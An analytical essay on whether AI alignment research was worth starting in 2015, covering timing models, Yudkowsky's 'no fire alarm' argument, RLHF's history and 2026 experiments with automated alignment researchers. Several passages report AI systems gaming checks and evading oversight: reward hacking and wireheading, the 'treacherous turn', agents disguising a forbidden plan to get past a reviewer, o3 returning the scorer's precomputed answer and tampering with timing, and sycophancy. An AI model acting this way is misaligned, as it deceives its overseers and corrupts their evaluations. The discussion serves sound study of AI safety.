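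The later human-level AI arrives, the more people will have had time to work on its risks, and the less difference one more researcher in 2015 makes. If it arrives early, few people will have done anything, and only those working now can prepare for it, because it will have happened before anyone else joins. An early arrival can therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would suggest.

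Cotton-Barratt compared two situations, AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") and AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). In each, the value of a little extra work is the probability of that situation, multiplied by how relevant present work would be to it, and divided by the total work the problem will have received. He collected estimates from researchers at his institute and used the medians. They thought "soon" 0.22 times as likely as "later". They judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to it, because people see near problems more clearly. And they expected a problem that comes later to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives:

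0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work aimed at an early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at a late one, even though an early arrival was much less likely under nearly all of the estimates.

Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that 1% more effort today means 1% more at every later date. A problem that arrives later benefits from that growth, and the advantage of the early one disappears. The model uses only the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of the work people have already done on each problem, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and tentatively concluded that people were neglecting the possibility of an early arrival.

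The inputs are guesses, and some vary widely. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Replacing the median with the lowest estimate changes the answer from 3.3 to about 0.5, and replacing it with the highest changes it to about 10. Cotton-Barratt said that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The Oxford researchers were also more doubtful about an early arrival than the AI researchers in the 2016 survey. The curve in the worked example makes arrival within twenty years about 0.7 times as likely as arrival in the following fifty, which is three times the ratio the Oxford researchers gave.

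The argument about doublings answers Ng better than the numbers do. It gives a reason to want some people working on alignment in 2015, but not a reason to want thousands. Each new researcher adds less than the one before, while the drawbacks that Ord described do not shrink as the field grows. A thousand researchers would have been just as nearsighted as ten, and most of them would have given up more obviously useful work. So it is consistent to think that Ng was right not to work on the problem himself and that somebody else should have.

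Cotton-Barratt accepted two of Ng's premises. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes his later project on how to divide safety work between near and distant problems, for which the institute recommended a grant of $119,670. The summary says that people will probably not have to deal with superintelligent systems for many years, and that developers are not expected to build them with the architectures of the day. In his report he also mentions the embarrassment that puts people off preparing. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look as if they wasted their time, and it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on that.

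Later work on funding points to a similar compromise. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly donors should spend money they could otherwise invest, allowing for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, diminishing returns and the growth of savings. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common term for roughly human-level AI.) It tentatively recommends that donors together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The title of its summary argues for spending more now, but even at the highest rate donors would still have about two-thirds of their money at the end of the first year. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

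### Can the work wait for better-informed successors?

Three months after Ng's Fusion interview, Scott Alexander made a five-step argument for starting work immediately, which the LessWrong thread quotes. He argued that people will eventually build human-level AI unless they destroy themselves first, that progress will continue far beyond that level, and that human survival will then depend on whether the machines' goals match ours. His fourth step was that useful research on this problem is possible now, and his fifth was that people should therefore probably begin it. He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps but only about 50% confident in the last two.

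Alexander's readers mostly accepted the steps of his argument he was sure of and attacked the others, as Ng had. One objection compared early work on AI risk to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when his best idea might have been to lock the punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. Alexander answered that the research he had in mind was closer to philosophy than to engineering. It was meant to identify problems that affect many kinds of mind, such as the tendency of anything that learns from rewards to seize control of the reward. But even if such research is possible, people in 2040 might do it better. Alexander gave three reasons for not leaving it to them.

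Alexander's most distinctive reason for starting early is that experience with weaker machines may be misleading. A system may behave well only because it can't yet do anything else. While people can easily switch off an AI whose goal is to cure cancer, it will do best to look for medicines, which they will support. Once they can't stop it, it may have more efficient and terrible options. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". Alexander compared it to heroin. Animal brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without developing protection against the drug, because no animal was clever enough to make it.

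The comparison also suggests an objection. Alexander mentions that heroin affects rats much as it affects humans, so a designer could have found the flaw by giving rats a drug they could never have made themselves. Researchers might similarly give a weak AI system access to its own reward, or a chance to escape supervision, and see what it does. This would not catch a system that knows it is being tested and behaves accordingly, as Russell fears, but earlier systems might try the same thing clumsily. Somebody still has to think of the flaw before anyone can test for it, which supports a version of Alexander's conclusion, though it does not show that anybody had to do so in 2015.

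Alexander also feared that AI might go from human-level to far beyond it in days or months, which people in the field call a "hard takeoff". A human-level program with perfect memory and a hundred times the speed would already be well ahead of any person, and it might then improve its own design. He also argued that human brains evolved from those of earlier apes in a few million years, too quickly for a complete redesign, so the difficult step may be building a rat's mind, and the rest may mostly involve making it larger. If so, people who plan to study the first human-level AI at their leisure will not have time.

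AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, according to Grace and colleagues. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Hanson also gives a low probability to a sudden takeoff, which he calls "foom". In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he argued that it was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk at the time, and complained that hardly anyone was discussing how likely it was.

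Hanson's objection is the more serious one, since a 10% chance of losing control of the world within two years would justify some preparation. If he is right that the case for urgency depends on a sudden takeoff, people who expect a gradual one should mostly wait. But they also need to believe that the years between human-level AI and superintelligence will be long enough for the work, and nobody knows how long the work will take.

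Alexander's remaining reason was that hard problems take a long time to solve. People have puzzled for about 345 years over Pascal's Wager, which asks whether a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does, without finding a fully general answer. A machine that reasons by multiplying probabilities and rewards could face the same difficulty, and the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2040. Alexander also recalled that the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand language. He was exaggerating a little, since they said in their proposal only that a summer's work could bring a significant advance on one or more of several problems, including language, though even that was far too optimistic.

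These examples show that researchers can badly underestimate a problem, but not that an early start would have helped. Pascal's Wager has gone unsolved for three and a half centuries, and another twenty-five years of the same sort of thinking may not solve it either. The difficulty that raises L also lowers p. As the table shows, someone who expects AI fairly soon gains less from an immediate start when the work is very slow. The argument from slowness is most persuasive to people who, like Ng, think AI may be centuries away, provided they also think progress is possible.

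### Who will give the signal?

Anyone who recommends waiting assumes that people will recognise when to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked this assumption in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), which begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when they began to cough.

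Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm removes that fear. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would produce warning signs but never a shared signal like a fire alarm, because people could respond to any achievement by saying the task was easier than they had thought, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

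Yudkowsky did not think that experts would see advanced AI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky granted that people had also said "fifty years" and been right, but he argued that a researcher who doesn't know how to build something feels the same way about it whether it is fifty years away or only a few.

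He tested this on a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One answer concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader has to use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs at the time got 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years. Within months, a paper reported about 70%, which did not refute the prediction but made it look less safe. This anecdote comes from one side of the argument, but it does show how much easier it is to say that something is decades away than to say what will not happen before then.

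A reader of the essay on LessWrong explained the difficulty with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty rolls, and should still expect to need twenty more just before the roll that succeeds. The survey curve in the worked example behaves similarly. At the start, the median wait for human-level AI is 45 years. If twenty years pass without it and people learn nothing else, the median wait from then on is about 48 years. People who plan to begin work when the danger feels close may therefore still be waiting when it arrives.

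A funder or a laboratory can choose a milestone in advance and commit to acting when AI reaches it, as the space agencies do with their thresholds for asteroids. It can do this without universal agreement, which matters because Yudkowsky shows that there will probably be no sign on which everyone agrees. One LessWrong commenter suggested training people to respond to some fairly arbitrary advance, much as children learn to respond to a fire alarm. Another wanted to survey researchers about what their own alarm would be, and a third added that they should say how much warning it would give. Ng has not named such a milestone in any dated version of his remark, and a sceptic who named one would have a much stronger case.

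The argument also applies in any year. Someone at the Dartmouth conference in 1956 could have said that there would be no alarm and that work on alignment should therefore begin at once, and it is hard to believe that much would have come of it. Yudkowsky removes one reason for waiting, the belief that people will know when to stop waiting, but he doesn't show that there is anything worth doing in the meantime. He knew this, and referred readers who doubted that there was useful work to do to several research agendas. He suggested that AI researchers who had read those and thought them worthless spend two hours by the clock sincerely trying to think of something better. He said that those who meant to work on alignment later should publish their best current scheme every six months, so that they did not get used to saying "later". This takes so little time that even someone who shares Ng's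 view of the timeline could hardly object to it.

Part of Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well. In his essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord reports that over five years the average Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI went from about fifty years away to about five, and that experts still disagree widely. He mentions a *Nature* article from that February which argued that existing systems already counted as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. If researchers cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived, they are unlikely to have agreed on a sign that it was ten years away. But Yudkowsky also expected people who said "later" to go on saying it, and many did not. Support for safety research among surveyed researchers grew sharply between 2016 and 2022, even though there was no alarm and the evidence was much disputed.

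In 2026, Ord gave a median forecast of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then. He compares officials who use the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He argues that the uncertainty will probably last until such AI arrives, so people who wait for it to clear will have only the crudest responses left. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on that possibility too much and neglect projects that need five years or more.

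He applied the same reasoning to whether he should write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. For years he had assumed there was no time to write one.

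## Could useful safety work be done in 2015?

Scott Alexander's readers had objected that Alan Turing could have done little about computer hacking in 1945 beyond locking up punch cards. This example supports Ng's point better than the Mars analogy does, because hacking has since become a real problem and we can check what would have helped.

Some theoretical work from the 1930s and 1940s still applies to computer security. In September 1945 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, finished a secret report on the theory of codes, in which he proved that one kind of cipher is unbreakable if people use it correctly. His theory applies to any machine that sends messages. In 1936 Alan Turing had shown that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can detect every computer virus. But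 most hacking exploits careless programming and careless people, and neither result helps much with those. Shannon was also working on an existing problem, wartime secrecy. General results can stay useful as machines change, but they may cover only a small part of the eventual problem.

Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that he wanted people to have the philosophy and mathematics ready before the engineering began. Nobody, he wrote, was proposing to write a conscience in 2015 and load it into an AI of 2075. As an analogy, he pointed out that physicists already know nothing can travel faster than light, although no spaceship comes near even half that speed. They also have a speculative idea for getting around the limit, the Alcubierre drive, which would contract space in front of a ship and expand it behind. If people built near-lightspeed ships in 2100 and needed to go faster than light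 by 2120, he argued, they would be glad not to spend half that time debating basic physics.

The light-speed limit is a real example of early knowledge about a machine that nobody can build. But Einstein arrived at it in 1905 while trying to reconcile mechanics with the theory of electricity and magnetism, not while planning for fast spaceships. A supporter of Ng could accept the example and conclude that researchers should do ordinary science, which will turn up the relevant limits anyway. Alexander himself was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible.

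### A learner that seizes its own reward

Alexander's most successful example of a problem that affects many designs comes from reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. The designer chooses a reward that should rise when the system does what the designer wants. But the machine has to compute and store that number somewhere, and a system that could change it directly would get more reward that way than by doing the work.

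Alexander described a similar problem in patients with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains, who press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and forget about love, money and friendship. AI researchers call this "wireheading". He also recalled, though he could not find a source for the story, a program that bred and mutated pieces of code and kept whichever scored best. It ended up with code that hacked the scoring function and set the score to an absurdly high number. An AI rewarded for the amount of cancer it cures might likewise set its counter to the largest number its memory can hold, then look for more memory.

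This reasoning applies to any system that learns from reward. Alexander wrote that he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AIs used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making. Developers now train the leading systems first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. So people in 2015 could know something useful about the AI of the 2020s.

His other examples have held up less well. He worried that a machine would take orders literally, so that one told to end world hunger might kill everyone who was starving. Today's language models usually interpret ordinary requests correctly, and the remaining difficulty, which he also saw, is getting them to act on that interpretation. Paradoxes like Pascal's Wager have so far played little visible part in training AI systems.

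Alexander was also wrong about when the reward problem would appear. He expected that dog-level AIs would not learn to hack their own rewards and that even human-level ones might not, so the problem might first appear in a superintelligence. His own story about the code-breeding program is evidence against this. Simple systems readily exploited faults in their scoring, which let researchers study the problem long before anyone had built a dangerous machine.

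### From a list of problems to a training method

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) turned worries like these into proposals for experiments. Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition under Ng at Baidu the year before and had since moved to Google Brain, the project Ng once led. He and his co-authors agreed with critics that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative. They listed five problems they considered ready for experiments and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot.

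The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop, or clean a factory the way it had learned to clean an office. It might also earn its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which is called reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could turn off its cameras. Amodei and colleagues treated wireheading as one form of reward hacking. The fifth problem was oversight. Nobody has time to inspect every room carefully, so training has to rely on signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, which a robot could hide under a rug.

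To help with oversight, they suggested training a model to predict the reward from a few careful evaluations, then using its predictions to train the robot. As a first test, they proposed that a program learn to play Atari games from only a few direct reports of its reward.

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried something close to this. They worked at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and both Amodei and Paul Christiano were authors of the 2016 paper too. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

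1. A program, called the agent, acts in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A neural network learns from these choices to predict reward, and its predictions train the agent.

The network assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for the first clip add up to R₁ and those for the second to R₂, the method takes the probability that a person will prefer the first clip to be:

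exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also allowed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

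The advantage is that nobody has to define a good backflip. A person only has to recognise the better of two attempts.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Ranged from failing the first level of one game to beating ordinary training on another |

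The experiments were small. The results with human feedback come from single runs, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips and two of the robot tasks. But people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

One instructive failure came from tests in which a program that knew the true score stood in for the human judges. When the program gave all its judgements at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. An agent playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a reward model fixed in advance might create new weaknesses. The remedy was to keep collecting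 comparisons while the agent learned. This is how productive engineering work usually goes. Within about a year, researchers had predicted a fault, produced it in a game and found at least a partial fix.

Other researchers built tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced simple environments for problems such as side effects and reward gaming. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at collecting the visible reward but failed where that reward did not match what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle such problems. The tests did not solve the problems, but they gave later researchers something to measure, which someone planning for overpopulation on Mars would not have had.

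Christiano first posted about learning from human judgements in 2015, the year of Ng's Mars remark. In 2017 he tried the method on the language models of the time, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. A working version took about two and a half times as long as he had predicted. In early 2022 OpenAI published a version for GPT-3, its large language model. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

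### The mathematics of ideal agents

MIRI took a very different approach. In 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, explained their plans to Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, and to Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who both had doubts. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing some AI project, thirty years later, a set of results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning, and he wanted to gather people who could work through the theoretical problems. He worried most about a system that rewrites its own code, because one bad change could permanently distort its purpose. He argued that testing would not remove this worry, because a superintelligence would operate in conditions its builders had never been able to test. Muehlhauser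 guessed that the easiest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought that people who put safety first would build something very different.

MIRI studied idealised agents. Its researchers asked how a perfect reasoner could trust a rewritten version of itself, and how such a reasoner should choose when others can predict its choice. In 2016 they published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

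Steinhardt did not accept that safety had to come first. He said that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained neural networks that nobody fully understood. Less than three years later, both men helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The leading companies have built something much closer to Muehlhauser's kluge than to an idealised agent, and MIRI's theory has had little visible effect on how they train it. By Yudkowsky's standard this is not a failure, since he never expected to fix such systems from outside, but the work has yet to help anyone. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, because it had come to think alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

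MIRI may also have contributed by drawing capable people to the subject. When Karnofsky asked what "Paul" was doing, Muehlhauser said that he was developing the "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of a MIRI workshop. This was Christiano, four years before the backflip experiment. He might have taken up alignment without MIRI, but an organisation that attracts such people can be useful even if its own theories produce no results. Ord argued this when he said that early work on growing the field was worth more than early research.

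### Would someone else have done it?

The history of RLHF refutes the claim that nobody in 2015 could do anything productive about how machines get their goals. It does not show that people needed to start then, because others might have invented the method anyway. Christiano and colleagues cite a long series of earlier attempts to train systems from human ratings and rankings. They also cite the algorithms Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind a behaviour from examples of it. Ng had therefore worked on one way for machines to learn goals from people fifteen years before he compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars, though not as a protection against superintelligence.

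This counts against Ng's claim that he could see nothing to work on, but it also suggests that ordinary AI research was already heading towards RLHF. Christiano accepted this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a review of his own work on the LessWrong forum. He had never thought RLHF would fail to appear, and he argued that the value lay in having it sooner. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it. Once the method worked, people could study its real faults and try to improve on it.

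One reader argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if not, because RLHF made AI more useful and so hastened its development. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. He also said that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits and does not automatically cancel them.

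He is right on both points, but the value of an earlier start depends on what people do with the extra time. In a concession that helps Ng, Christiano said the most compelling argument against his work was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well even with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He granted that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

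### Did safety research speed up AI?

The reader who disagreed most with Christiano credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. This reader estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that would make regulation harder. Christiano thought that training on good sample conversations would have produced a very similar product. In his view, people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they had not noticed how good language models had become.

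The commenters looked for evidence in Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, which launched in February 2023 and insulted and threatened some users. One took this behavior as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but was guessing about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later, while his critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work between 2017 and 2020 at a few days.

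Even sixteen weeks is short compared with the lead times people have in mind. In the earlier example, with the survey dates and twenty years of work, AI arriving sixteen weeks sooner adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk that the work finishes too late, while starting the work at once instead of in twenty years cuts that risk by about 20 points. But the estimates in weeks are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the race between companies, which may take less care when hurried, whatever the arrival date.

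The dispute also limits what either side can claim from ChatGPT. The more difference RLHF made to the product, the better an example it is of early safety research that changed a real system, but the more serious the charge that it hastened AI.

### Does any of it apply to superintelligence?

RLHF trains a system to produce what people judge to be good. This works reasonably well as long as people can tell good work from bad. If a system writes a program too long for anyone to check, or a plan whose effects will take years to appear, the training rewards whatever looks right to the judges. Christiano's reasons that simple versions of the approach may fail include the difficulty of judging consequences and the possibility that a system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

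Deployed systems have already shown a mild form of the first problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Christiano always meant RLHF as a first step, and hoped to go on to methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, for instance by debating a question in front of a human judge. These methods use the same machinery as RLHF, since they also train a system on judgements that are expensive to obtain. He thinks they could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than humans, but does not claim that they would work for a vastly superior one. He considers it an open question for experiments whether systems will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions. He thinks existing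 arguments make such deception plausible but cannot justify 90% confidence in it rather than 50%.

Christiano also expects people to do the great majority of effective safety work on systems much closer to being dangerous. This is nearly Ord's position and not far from Ng's, but Christiano regards early work as a way to give the later work a better starting point.

### When AI systems do the research

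Two experiments in 2026 gave some support to the expectation that later work will be more productive. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, whereas Ng had complained in 2015 of a shortage of directions. Anthropic, where the work took place, announced it in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and asked how alignment research could keep up now that AI models were helping to develop their successors.

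The larger experiment followed in August and was reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closed.

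For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to first pass the best human idea. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly $130 in model use, not counting the chips, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

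Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Anthropic reports that on deception Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The check for damage to other abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but these drops did not count as failures.

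In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, this training had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. If results like this hold up outside Anthropic, Ord's guess that early research might be worth less than a tenth of later research will look reasonable for problems of this kind.

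The same experiment produced the behaviour that Alexander described in 2015. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and one agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

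METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reported a more direct case in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model was given the task of writing a fast program. It found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own and interfered with the timing. This is very like Alexander's half-remembered story about the code-breeding program. It confirms that he had identified a real problem, and that the problem still existed after people had known about it for ten years.

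Automated researchers can only improve what somebody has found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose answers people struggle to judge. Judging a superintelligence is research of that kind. They also warn that some faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them, and that others may appear only over days of work, which would slow each experiment.

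The agents also depended on what people had already written. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. On power-seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences between answers, mostly with a newer method that uses the same comparison formula as the 2017 experiments. Chen and colleagues tried removing the initial literature survey only once, in a run on flattery, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. Much of the literature the agents relied on dates from 2023 or later, so their reliance on it is better evidence for doing research before automation arrives than for having started in 2015.

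## Did trading analogies clarify the disagreement?

By 2026, people could judge early safety research by its results. In 2015 they argued mostly from comparisons, and anyone who accepted a comparison also accepted an answer to whether such research was possible. To find each one convincing, a listener has to believe that AI matches the case described in its row:

| Comparison | When the danger arrives | How certain it is | Who causes it | Can people do useful work beforehand? |
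|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation on Mars (Ng) | Centuries from now | It may never happen | Settlers whom nobody has sent yet | No |
| A move to Mars without air (Russell) | On landing | Certain | The travellers | Yes, and they know what they need |
| An asteroid (Russell) | On a known date, fifty years away | Certain | Nobody | Yes, using known physics |
| A message from aliens (Hawking and colleagues) | In a few decades | Arrival certain, intentions unknown | The aliens | Presumably, but the story doesn't say what |
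| Turing and computer hacking (Alexander's readers) | Decades later | Certain, in hindsight | Later programmers and criminals | Hardly any |

Researchers disagreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how soon it might arrive, so they had to settle that dispute before they could choose the right comparison. Russell's asteroid analogy will appeal to someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous and a few decades away, while Ng's Mars analogy will appeal to someone who thinks it is remote. Deciding which one AI resembles requires evidence about when such machines might arrive and what they would be like, which neither analogy provides.

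In *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, the blogger Montgomery (2023) tried to refute Ng's comparison by listing differences between AI and Mars. He wrote that Mars is far away, changes little and is fairly easy to understand, while AI is here on Earth, improves quickly and is opaque. But any two things differ in countless ways, and of the differences he listed, only the speed of improvement bears directly on Ng's claim that the danger is remote. Montgomery also treated the Mars line as a forecast that had already failed. AI had impressed many people by April 2023, but eight years can't disprove an estimate of "hundreds of years" and can only make it look less likely.

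### What a comparison can prove

An analogy can also work as a counterexample to a general rule, and then it doesn't have to resemble AI closely. Russell's asteroid example refutes the rule that nobody should work on a danger fifty years away, and Ng's Mars example refutes the rule that people should work now on every possible future disaster. Both men were right about something, but neither example shows what to do about AI.

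The best argument that the exchange helped is that the asteroid analogy distinguishes when the danger will come from how long people will need to prepare, two questions that Ng's line conflates. Anyone who understands this analogy will no longer think that a distant date settles the matter. The hacking comparison similarly helped clarify the other side's case. With it, one can grant that the danger was real and only decades away, and still question what anyone could have done about it.

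But people had already separated the questions without the asteroid analogy. Ord's essay on the timing of research appeared in 2014. In May 2015, a year before Russell's earliest known use of the asteroid, Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that sceptics and worriers differed about when to start preparing rather than about when human-level AI would arrive. He also quoted David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had told McAllester that when people asked him for a date, he said between five and five hundred years. McAllester made most of Russell's point without an analogy when he concluded that, with so much uncertainty, it seemed prudent to consider the problem.

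The asteroid analogy made the distinction easier to remember, though not everyone grasped it. Russell put the analogy on his slides in May 2016, but that September Etzioni still inferred "no threat" from "more than 25 years".

### Did both sides want the same thing?

Alexander was answering journalists who had quoted Ng and LeCun as proof that real AI researchers were not worried. He listed researchers who were worried, including Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Then he argued that the field was not really split. He said the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with the two points sceptics kept making, that nobody was near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He said both sides wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary parts of the problem, without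 panic or bans.

When asked to clarify his position, LeCun, a sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. He gave the example of the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was in wide use. Russell, who was worried about AI risk, used the same precedent in his talks. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own, but he still thought the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small.

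Alexander named Ng as one of the sceptics whom journalists kept quoting, but offered no statement in which Ng recommended early work. Ng instead said in the Fusion interview, which Splinter carries, that such work was not productive, and that objection applies to a couple of bright people as much as to a thousand. He came closest to recommending it ten months after Alexander's essay, when he told the audience Higginbotham describes that he could tolerate a committee, which is weaker than asking for one.

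The two sides also agreed on less than it seems. LeCun asked for ethics panels, which need not do technical research on alignment. A few capable people were already working on the problem in 2015, at MIRI and in Oxford, so recommending that a few do so changed nothing. The practical question was whether more people should join them, and Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund more work. Alexander himself conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. He thought they depended mostly on whether AI might surpass human level too fast for anyone to respond.

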